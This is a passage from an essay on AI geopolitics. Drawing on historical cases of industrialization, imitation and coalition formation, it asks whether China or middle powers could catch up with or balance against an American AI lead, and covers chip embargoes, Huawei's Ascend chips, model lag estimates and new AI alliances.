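Other countries control the most important inputs for AI. The Netherlands makes the essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Together, these suppliers could slow an American lead far more by withholding their goods than China could alone, so Davidson treats the trading bloc as the unit that must pull ahead. But an embargo gives its target a reason to use force while its stocks last, as the oil embargo on Japan did in 1941, and here the target would be the strongest state in the world.

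### How much of the Japanese case carries over to China

| Condition | Japan, 1941 | Japan, 1980s | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations with the United States | Hostile | Ally under American protection | Rival |
| Government | Dominated by the military | Democracy | One-party state |
| Economy compared with America's | 23 percent (1940) | About 40 percent (1990) | 130 to 140 percent |
| What the United States withheld | Most of its oil | Some sales and some aircraft technology | The best AI chips and the machines to make them |
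| Means of retaliation | Seizing oil by force | Few | Rare earths |
| Nuclear weapons | None | American protection | Its own |

The economic figures for 1990 and 2026 are adjusted for differences in living costs. The 2026 figure is a range because it is based on estimates for 2024, which differ.

China resembles 1980s Japan mostly in its commercial ties with the United States. Both countries sold the United States far more than they bought from it, American companies earn money in both, and the Chinese and American governments still bargain. These conditions help to keep trade disputes from becoming disputes about survival. China's political position is different from Japan's, because it doesn't rely on the United States for protection and its economy is already the larger of the two at domestic prices. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China*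 (2019) points out that Japan was already rich when its rivalry with the United States began, while the Chinese are on average still fairly poor, which leaves them more room to grow. The Star's *The old US trade war with Japan looms over today’s dispute* (2018) adds that China has studied what happened to Japan and is likely to resist harder.

The Japanese case gives little reason to expect China to give way. The reasons to expect peace come from the Cold War instead. China has nuclear weapons, makes some of its own chips and doesn't need American chips to feed its people or run its armed forces.

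A chip embargo is also less dangerous than an oil embargo, because chips keep working for years while oil is used up, so the target faces no date when its operations would have to stop. It would still fall behind. If China could get no new chips while American computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China's would drop from a seventh of America's to about a forty-fourth in two years. A Chinese government that sees AI as one industry among many could accept that. If it came to believe that AI would decide which country dominates the others, it would face a deadline much like the one Japan's leaders faced in 1941.

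## Catching up at home: crash industrialization and imitation

A state that can't buy what it needs from the leader has to build it at home. The government controls this internal balancing, so Kenneth Waltz considered it more reliable than alliances in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard modern statement of balance-of-power theory. But it may be too slow. Japan needed 37 years to go from a country that Western gunboats could coerce to one that could defeat Russia, although the Soviet Union needed only four to match the American atomic bomb.

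### Why laggards copy

Waltz compared states to firms in a market. A firm that ignores its rival's better methods loses money, and a state that does the same may lose a war, so weaker competitors copy the weapons and methods of the strongest and they all grow more alike. He claimed only that states that fail to copy will suffer for it, not that every state copies, which makes the theory hard to refute.

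In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos made the idea that states imitate one another easier to test by asking whom they copy and when. He argues that they copy whoever has recently proved its methods in war, and that they copy sooner and more fully when they feel threatened. Chile had hostile neighbours, and in 1885 it hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to rebuild its army on German lines. Argentina followed some years later. Brazil felt safer and moved more slowly, and after Germany's defeat in 1918 it hired French instructors instead.

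The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that the further behind a country starts, the faster it may grow once it begins to industrialize, because it can copy machines that took the pioneers generations to develop. However, it also needs a substitute for things the pioneers had, such as private savings and experienced managers. Large banks filled this gap in Germany. Russia was further behind, and there the state filled it by raising money through taxes that peasants could barely pay, so on this account a later start brings more coercion along with faster growth.

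### Four attempts

| Attempt | Years | What the state diverted | Human cost | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meiji Japan, 1868–1905 | 37 | A heavy land tax; after 1895, often 40 percent or more of the national budget for the armed forces | About 80,000 soldiers dead in the war with Russia; severe rural hardship | Military parity with Russia in East Asia, almost no gain in relative output |
| Soviet five-year plans, 1928–1940 | 12 | Investment doubled to about a quarter of output | Roughly 5 to 9 million famine deaths | From 29 to 45 percent of American output |
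| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | 4 | Several hundred thousand workers, many of them prisoners | Radiation sickness and deaths in the mines, never fully counted | A working bomb, though far fewer than the United States had |
| China's Great Leap Forward, 1958–1961 | 3 to 4 | About 90 million people sent to make steel | Roughly 15 to 45 million famine deaths | None |

The leaders who took power in Japan in 1868 had watched Britain defeat China twice. From 1871 to 1873 the new government sent many of its leading ministers around the United States and Europe to study what to copy, and by the mid-1870s it employed more than 500 foreign experts. It modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then, after Germany defeated France in 1871, on Germany's, much as Resende-Santos would predict. Farmers paid for much of this through a tax of 3 percent of the value of their land, due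 in cash whatever the harvest. After revolts, the government cut the rate to 2.5 percent in 1877.

Japan defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05 with a much smaller economy. On Maddison's figures, its output was about 30 percent of Russia's in 1870 and 31 percent in 1913, so it hardly gained on Russia. It won by concentrating its resources on the armed forces and by buying abroad. British shipyards had built all six of the battleships with which it began the war, and foreign lenders covered about two fifths of the war's cost. A lagging country can therefore become dangerous long before it catches up economically, at least when it fights close to home against an enemy that is far from its own.

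From the 1860s, China's Qing dynasty also bought arsenals and warships from abroad, including two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy. Japan destroyed much of that fleet in the war of 1894–95. The Qing government collected little tax for a country of China's size, and its regional fleets answered to different officials, so the southern ships largely stayed out of the war.

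In February 1931, ten years and four months before Germany invaded, Stalin told a conference of industrial managers that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries. "We must make good this distance in ten years," he said, or be crushed.

A simple formula shows how much he was asking. Suppose a country is *L* years behind a leader that grows at a rate *g*, and wants to draw level in *T* years. It has to cover *L* + *T* years of the leader's growth in *T* years, so its output must be multiplied every year by

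(1 + *g*)^((*L* + *T*)/*T*)

If the leader grows 2 percent a year, a country fifty years behind must grow 12.6 percent a year to catch up in ten years, and a country a hundred years behind must grow 24 percent a year. On Maddison's figures, Soviet output grew about 5 percent a year between 1928 and 1940. That was fast for the time, but the Soviet Union also gained on the United States in large part because of the Great Depression, which left American output in 1940 only 17 percent above its 1928 level. If American output had grown 3 percent a year, Soviet output in 1940 would have been 37 percent of the American level instead of 45 percent.

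The Soviet Union bought much of its new industry from the country it wanted to overtake. An American engineering firm designed the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, modeling it on the one in Gary, Indiana, and the Detroit architect Albert Kahn's firm designed tractor factories, some of which later built tanks. Western companies welcomed the business because they were short of orders during the Depression. The Soviet government paid partly with grain, exporting about 5 million tons in 1931, and it kept exporting smaller amounts while millions starved. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that household consumption fell from about 80 percent of output in 1928 to a little over half in 1937.

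Economists disagree about whether the sacrifice even helped the economy. Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that heavy investment sped up growth, but that forcing peasants into collective farms added little. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, estimate that Stalin's policies caused Soviet citizens a loss equivalent to 24 percent of their consumption in 1928–1940 and brought a gain of 16 percent after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the two roughly cancelled out, before counting the harm from political repression. On either account, most of the industrial growth did not require the famine. The factories did matter in the war, though, and in 1942 the Soviet Union built more than twice as many tanks as Germany.

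### What espionage saved the Soviet bomb project

Stalin made the atomic bomb a top priority two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That bomb was a copy of the American design dropped on Nagasaki, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described to Soviet intelligence in 1945. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved one to two years. Soviet physicists also had their own design, lighter and more powerful than the copy, and their test of it in 1951 supports his estimate.

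Some of the most useful information was public. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work, and the American government published a general account of how it had made one. Even with that account and the secrets Fuchs passed on, the Soviet Union still needed uranium. Its first reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and ran partly on uranium that Soviet troops had seized in Germany. In a contemporary estimate that Holloway cites, the CIA put the project's workforce at 330,000 to 460,000 people, most of them in mining. Stolen secrets shortened the design work, but the speed of the project depended mainly on how quickly the state could mine and process uranium.

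### Why the Great Leap Forward failed

In the mid-1950s China industrialised quickly with Soviet machines, blueprints and advisers. In 1958 Mao Zedong tried to go faster without them. He had announced that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years, and soon shortened that to two or three. The government doubled the year's steel target, and villagers melted down pots and tools in home-made furnaces. About 3 million of the 11 million tons of steel China claimed for 1958 were useless.

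The furnaces also took workers away from the harvest. Local officials who wanted to please their superiors reported a grain harvest of 375 million tons when the true harvest was about 200 million, and the state took its share based on the inflated figure. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew about 1,400 experts, and in 1961 Chinese output fell by more than a quarter, according to official figures.

### What made catching up work

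In all four attempts, the state could force its people to save, so that power can't explain why three reached at least some of their aims and the fourth didn't. The Qing case suggests that a state needs this power, and the Great Leap suggests that it is dangerous when nobody dares to report that a plan is failing.

Access to foreign machines and experts distinguishes the cases better. Japan and the Soviet Union had both. The Great Leap Forward had neither, and it replaced proven technology with village furnaces. The Soviet bomb project had little open help, but it had stolen plans and captured German uranium and scientists. The industrial technology being imported was also fairly simple by later standards. A foreign engineer could install a spinning machine or a blast furnace and teach local workers to run it within months.

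Time without a major war mattered too. Japan had 26 years before it fought China, while the Soviet Union had barely enough time. China in 1958 was at peace and still failed, so a state must also use the time well. The cases are few and were all chosen because they are famous, so nobody can say how much each condition contributed.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons is harder now than in the early twentieth century, because modern weapons are so complex that a rival can no longer learn to build them from plans and samples. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had its own ships of that type in service within about three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, despite extensive Chinese cyber-espionage, and for years China struggled to build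 good enough engines for it.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) adds that a technology spreads slowly when it requires organisations to change. He distinguishes an innovation's financial cost from the reorganisation it requires. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but they don't require the rest of the armed forces to work differently. Aircraft carriers require both money and a new way of running a navy, with pilots, deck crews and escort ships practising together for years. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. China put its first carrier, built from an unfinished Soviet hull, into service in 2012.

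By Horowitz's argument, the leader can also be at a disadvantage, because old and successful organisations find it hard to change. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies soon used it better.

### How many months behind?

China's AI companies already have an advantage similar to the bomb project's, since they can study what the leaders have done. Most of their best models have *open weights*, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

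Results from newer tests mostly fall in the same range. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026. AISI, its British counterpart, tested the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a series of estimates for the best open models, most of which are now Chinese.

| What the test compared | Who estimated it | Lag behind the best American models |
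|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | DeepSeek's figures, as read by CAISI | about 2 months |
| Best open models, general ability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking, June 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The first two rows both describe DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics competitions, close to the best American model's 96 to 100, but only 44 percent against 78 on a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. Private tests are a better guide to ability because companies can tune a model to well-known public tests, and questions from those tests can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found the same pattern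 across 17 benchmarks, where open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

Rankings can also mislead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed above a recent American flagship model in a popular ranking of chatbots while costing 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test in which the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. The test covered only hacking, but that skill matters to governments.

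China may still be gaining on the United States. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 3 percent below the best American model on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with a 15 percent gap for the best Chinese model earlier in the year, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese, though, and a few points on one public test are weak evidence of how many months China lags. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed, from six to ten months for earlier open models, whereas the LessWrong post found that it had grown since January 2025. The safest reading is that the lag has stayed within the same range for about three years.

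Keeping a lag constant is an achievement when the leader moves this fast, but catching up requires moving even faster. By the formula above, closing a seven-month lag within a year would require progressing about 1.6 times as fast as the American companies.

### Huawei's chips

In chips, China least resembles Japan in 1900 or the Soviet Union in 1930, because the leader won't sell it the best machines. Its main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Since each Nvidia chip is far more powerful, the total computing power of Huawei's chips comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

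Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and Chinese firms have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. About half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Stan (2026) writes in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory.

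The memory shortage has pushed prices up. Huawei raised the quoted price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and provides roughly six times as much raw computing power per dollar as the Huawei card at its new price.

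More memory would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 percent. After that, the weakness of the chips themselves becomes the main limit. China can't buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, and Epoch AI doubts China will have its own before 2030, so Huawei's chips will probably stay three to four years behind.

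Horowitz's point about organisations also applies here, because engineers have to learn to use the chips. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks scarcity might eventually solve this problem, because Chinese companies that have to use Ascend chips will find the faults in Huawei's software. Huawei can then fix them, as Nvidia has done with American customers for years.

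### Does copying get easier or harder?

One argument that catching up is getting easier is that little of an AI model is physical. Someone can copy a model in hours, but not a steelworks. A weaker company can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, a method called *distillation*. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of the method. China also has the researchers and electricity to make use of what it copies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones, and notes that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

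But distillation can't teach a company much about an unreleased model, and the company still needs computing power to train and run the copy. American companies have also begun to block distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these blocks and the new American rule on rented computing power are delaying Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

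Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Slower releases add to the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If a company's new model matches what the leaders had seven months earlier, the company will be thirteen months behind just before its next release if that comes after six months, and nineteen months behind if it comes after a year. Other Chinese companies may release something better in the meantime, and Moonshot has a reason to emphasise the harm done by US chip controls.

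The most convincing reason to expect followers to have more trouble catching up in AI is that the leader's progress could accelerate. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with an American economy that barely grew for a decade, and its physicists copied a bomb whose design stayed useful for years. A follower in AI would have neither advantage if Kokotajlo is right that faster AI research would make copies obsolete before they were finished.

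Even if China's models were only slightly behind the leader's, it could do much less with them. If both countries used the computing power they have added since 2022 to run automated workers of the same quality, China would get them seven months later and could run only about a seventh as many. Those workers would matter less if companies were slow to use them, and most companies are still slow to use AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 5,000 European firms, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, only 7 percent used AI significantly. A follower that reorganised its factories and offices faster could get more out of fewer chips, as the American and Japanese navies did with a British invention.

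China can probably stay within a year of the leading models as long as it can buy, rent or copy them. Matching American computing power with its own chips will take much longer. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. If the Chinese government expected AI to settle the balance of power before then, it could not count on catching up at home. It would have to get chips from abroad or find other countries willing to help it hold the leader back.

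## How long balancing coalitions take to form

A state that can't catch up with the leader alone can ally with others against it. This external balancing looks faster than building factories, since governments can negotiate a treaty in months. Waltz expected it whenever one state grew too strong, because such power "elicits the opposition of others" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). But coalitions able to stop a rising power have taken from four to thirty-six years to form, and none has formed against the United States since the Cold War.

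### Why allies hesitate

Stopping a powerful state helps every country it threatens, including those that did nothing. Suppose five states face the same threat, and each unit that one of them spends on resisting it is worth 0.4 to each of the five. The group gains 2 from each unit, but the state that spends it gets back only 0.4, so each would rather leave the spending to the others. A state with a bigger stake, which gains 1.2 from each unit it spends, would do so even if nobody else did.

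In the 1930s, France and Britain each tried to leave the other to confront Germany. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Yet before 1914 the European powers had tied themselves tightly to their allies. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) attribute the difference to what governments believed about war. Before 1914 they mistakenly thought that attackers had the advantage and an ally could collapse quickly, so they felt they could not let one fight alone. In the 1930s they thought, also mistakenly, that defenders had the advantage and an ally could hold out without much help.

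States far from the rising power also have more reason to delay. A neighbour has the most to fear and can defend itself from behind its own border, while a distant state has to pay to send its army abroad. In China in the third century BC, the state of Qin exploited this by befriending distant states while it attacked nearby ones. Its rivals formed several coalitions and won some battles, but no coalition lasted. Qin conquered five of them between 230 and 222 BC while Qi, the most distant, stayed out, and then conquered Qi in 221 BC.

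Governments may also disagree about who the threat is, or have older quarrels with the states they would need as allies. Trade can discourage or encourage opposition to the leader. A country that sells a lot to the leader loses customers by opposing it, but when Napoleon banned European trade with Britain, the damage to Russia's trade helped turn it against him. Schweller studies *bandwagoning*, or joining the stronger side, which some states do because they expect a share of the winnings. Italy did this when it entered the Second World War in June 1940, as France was about to fall.

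### Power, threat and territory

Waltz thought that states balance against power. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that they balance against threat, which depends on a state's power, how close it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive it seems. This *balance-of-threat theory* explains the Cold War better than Waltz's does. In 1950 the American economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet one, yet Western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, whose army was in the middle of Germany. The theory's weakness is that perceived intentions can explain almost any alliance after the event, unless there is evidence of what governments feared beforehand.

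Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances within Europe with alliances in the worldwide maritime system over the past five centuries. Great powers often allied against the strongest state in Europe, but much less often against the strongest sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller, and alliances with it became larger and more common. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting markets more than their rivals' territory. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), found that even in Europe, states balanced consistently only against a land power that was close to dominating the continent. Only a handful of states have led at sea since 1500, so the maritime result may depend heavily on the particular histories of Britain and the United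 States. One exception to it is the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain.

Most of this evidence comes from Europe, where scholars developed the theory. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore collected eight studies of other times and places, from Assyria around 900 BC to East Asia in 1900, including ancient India, Rome and the China that Qin conquered. The contributors examined whether several powers survived or one came to control most of the others, and whether threatened states allied, armed and copied the leader's methods. One power usually came to dominate. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, conclude that the cases don't fit any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

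The studies are strong evidence against a universal law of balancing, but they are less informative about the present. An ancient empire could add a conquered neighbour's farmland and soldiers to its own, which made the next conquest easier. No state can do that to a country with nuclear weapons. The obstacles to cooperation haven't changed as much, and a rising power can still buy off coalition members one at a time.

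An AI leader might resemble a sea power more than a land power, because it would want customers and have little use for its rivals' land. Levy and Thompson's evidence suggests that many countries would then side with it. But hacking and cheap drones might reach anywhere, whereas Britain's navy could not reach most inland capitals. By Walt's criteria, such a leader could threaten countries that had always relied on distance for protection.

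### Five rising powers and the coalitions against them

The table measures each lag from the year when other governments could see that the balance had shifted to the year when enough great powers had committed themselves to stop the rising state. The last two columns give the factor by which the ratio of a leader's output to a rival's would rise during each lag under two hypothetical growth gaps. In the first, the leader grows 7 percent a year and the rival 2 percent, and in the second, the leader grows 30 percent and the rival 3 percent.

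| Rising power | Visible shift | Working coalition | Lag in years | 7% against 2% | 30% against 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1792 | 1813 | 21 | 2.7 | about 130 |
| Germany, until France and Russia allied | 1871 | 1894 | 23 | 3.0 | about 210 |
| Germany, until Britain joined them | 1871 | 1907 | 36 | 5.6 | over 4,000 |
| Germany under Hitler | 1933 | 1941 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
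| United States | 1991 | none by 2026 | at least 35 | at least 5.3 | over 3,000 |

In November 1792 French armies overran what is now Belgium, and the government in Paris offered help to any people that wanted to recover its liberty. Britain had assembled a coalition by the following spring, so if any coalition counts, the lag was under a year. But that coalition lost, as did the next several. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria first fought France together in August 1813, when Austria joined the other three. By that measure, the lag was almost 21 years.

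Scholars disagree about why the coalition that defeated Napoleon took so long to form. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argue that most states avoided Napoleon or accepted his rewards, and balanced against him only after he lost his army in Russia in 1812. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that these states did fight, and left the war because they lost. Of the ten departures from British-led coalitions that Whiteneck lists, eight followed a defeat, an invasion or the threat of one.

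Whiteneck also models a continental state's choice of whether to join a coalition when France threatens it, ranking the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Without active British help, staying out ranks 2 and joining ranks 1. With British money, ships and troops, joining ranks 4 and staying out ranks 1. Because Whiteneck chose these rankings with the history in mind, they describe the argument but don't test it. Still, the final coalition formed after Britain had committed an army to Portugal and Spain and paid large subsidies to its allies. The French case also shows that forming an alliance quickly may not be enough. France had mass conscription and its enemies didn't, so the allies needed years of internal balancing before external balancing worked.

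Germany defeated France and became a single empire in 1871. Otto von Bismarck, its chancellor, used treaties to keep France isolated for two decades. France and Russia completed an alliance in January 1894, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Neither British agreement promised military help, but Germany's three strongest rivals had stopped working against one another. By then German output was just overtaking Britain's.

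The lag in balancing against Germany is much shorter if it starts when Germany began to look dangerous, some time after it became strong. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and France and Russia allied four years later. It began building a battle fleet to rival Britain's in 1898, and Britain aligned with France and Russia six to nine years later. Of the cases in the table, this one best supports Walt's claim that states balance against threats over Waltz's claim that they balance against power.

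The coalition of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States against Germany took about eight years to form. In October 1933 Hitler took Germany out of the League of Nations and the international disarmament talks, so other governments could see that it meant to rearm. Britain and France went to war with Germany in 1939, but France fell in 1940, and the United States did not join Britain and the Soviet Union until December 1941. The coalition would probably have taken longer to form if Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union that June and declared war on the United States in December.

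By May 1945 the Soviet army occupied much of central and eastern Europe. Twelve countries signed the treaty that created NATO about four years later, in April 1949, though the alliance had no joint command until 1951, so six years would also be a reasonable figure. The United States was rich enough, and had enough at stake, to bear most of the cost whatever the others did, like the state in the example that gets 1.2 back for each unit it spends. Waltz made a similar point about a world with two superpowers, in which neither can rely on a smaller ally to balance the other. The treaty came only fourteen months after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 alarmed Western governments.

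The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and left the United States without an equal. Waltz called the result "unnatural" and expected others to restore the balance. A special issue of the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* (2011) noted that the European Union, China and others together had enough economic power to do so. France and Germany made a brief attempt in 2003, over the invasion of Iraq, but it achieved little. In 2022 China and Russia announced a friendship with "no limits" but did not promise to defend each other. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that no coalition formed because America's strength made opposing it "prohibitively costly" for any other major power. Levy and Thompson do not find the absence of a coalition puzzling, since the United States is a sea power.

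Some scholars saw *soft balancing* in these years, meaning diplomatic obstruction that stops short of a military alliance. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. They have the better case here, because votes and summits don't increase the weaker side's military or industrial strength.

### Slower than a boom

If a leader's economy grows 7 percent a year and its rival's grows 2 percent, the ratio between them rises by a factor of about 1.6 over ten years. At 30 percent against 3, it rises by a factor of about 10. In the past, even a very slow coalition could form in time. Between 1871 and 1907, while Britain was deciding how to respond, German output rose by about 38 percent relative to British output. A leader growing 30 percent a year against 3 would gain that much in less than a year and a half. The largest figures in the table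 only illustrate the mismatch between the speed of growth and the speed of coalition formation, since no economy could keep up such growth for decades.

A coalition also has to form before the leader outweighs everyone else combined. A country with a quarter of world output that grew 30 percent a year, against 3 percent elsewhere, would reach that point in just under five years, barely longer than NATO took to form. If only half of the rest of the world (by output) were willing to join, the coalition would have less than two years. If the leader grew 7 percent a year and the rest of the world 2 percent, the full coalition would have 23 years, which is longer than even the coalition against Napoleon took to form.

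This comparison may make coalitions look slower than they would be, because governments that can wait usually do. A rival that doubled its lead in three years would frighten them sooner than imperial Germany did. The French and Soviet cases support this, since armies had changed the balance within months and the first response to France took less than a year. Growth also takes time to become military power, which gives other governments a few more years to respond. A coalition with nuclear weapons could deter an invasion without matching the leader's output, but it would have to match much of that output to keep any influence over trade or technology.

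### The leader's own alliances

Existing allies can act much faster than states that must first settle old quarrels. After the American chip controls of October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in outline to similar limits on chipmaking equipment within about four months, and both had rules in force within a year. Close partners can still face delays. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and both already had modern armies that trained with the alliance. Finland became a member in eleven months, while Sweden took nearly two years because Turkey and Hungary held up its entry.

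AI might speed up diplomacy too, by drafting treaties, finding bargains that suit every member or checking that everyone keeps their promises. We can't tell from historical cases how much this would help. The long delays in the table came from conflicting interests and fear of being left to fight alone, not from translation or drafting. The leader would also have the best AI, and could use it to identify the coalition's weakest member and offer that member a deal.

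If the United States is the AI leader, existing alliances mostly favour it. On Davidson's rounded figures, it and its main allies already produce just over half of world output. A coalition of everyone else would therefore have the smaller combined economy even before the boom began, unless some of those allies changed sides. Under Walt's theory, they might do so if they feared what the leader would do with its new power more than they feared Russia or China.

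### Pooling AI resources in 2025 and 2026

Governments have formed AI groupings quickly, but the biggest ones have formed around the two leading countries. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) lists nine signatories as of 19 January, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists 24 as of September, including the European Union, which joined after France dropped its opposition. In July 2026, about a year after proposing it, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which, like Pax Silica, is not a military alliance. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

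Other countries want to depend less on both leaders. Fortune (2026) describes "middle powers", including Canada, France and South Korea, that are trying to build their own AI systems. In April the Canadian company Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced a partnership. TahawulTech reported that their governments had agreed two months earlier to expand computing capacity together. This behaviour fits what the political scientist Christopher Layne calls *leash-slipping*, in which states that don't fear an attack by the leader still want enough strength to act independently of it.

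In June 2026, the United States gave other countries a good reason to form a balancing coalition when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

The middle powers have little computing power to pool. The EU has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about three quarters, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Even if every other country, including China, combined its chips, the coalition would have a third of America's computing power, although its combined economy would be three times as large as America's. On this measure, it is already too late for a coalition. The Paris Peace Forum is more hopeful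 and argues that the middle powers could build competitive models by sharing computing power, talent and data.

Pooling resources can take years even inside an existing union. The European Commission announced plans for very large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", in February 2025, opened bidding in July 2026, and doesn't expect the first to operate until about the middle of 2028. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will have risen about twentyfold between the announcement and the opening. The EU and its members are offering up to €10 billion, while five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Brookings blames the delay on governments competing over where to put the data centres and whose company should lead, and on budget rules that require every member's consent.

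Japan's own project, Noetra, is backed by 44 companies and organisations. It aims to produce a model for robots around 2030 and plans to train it on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still cut off its chip supply. Brookings suggests building a wider coalition around Noetra, with European and South Korean governments promising to buy what it makes. It says the coalition should follow the example of Airbus, which had capital and binding orders, rather than the European cloud project Gaia-X, which had little money and no product of its own.

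The United States may also discourage such efforts. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at China's organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an independent European or Asian project. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

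Many smaller countries may decide that joining a leader is safer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies, but finds that for many middle powers the most coherent one is to align deliberately with either the United States or China. The countries that supply America's chip industry show no sign of using their position to slow its lead. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all signed Pax Silica. Even Brookings, which wants the middle powers to build a coalition, warns them against using their place in the chip supply chain to apply pressure.

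## When states have attacked early, and when they have held back

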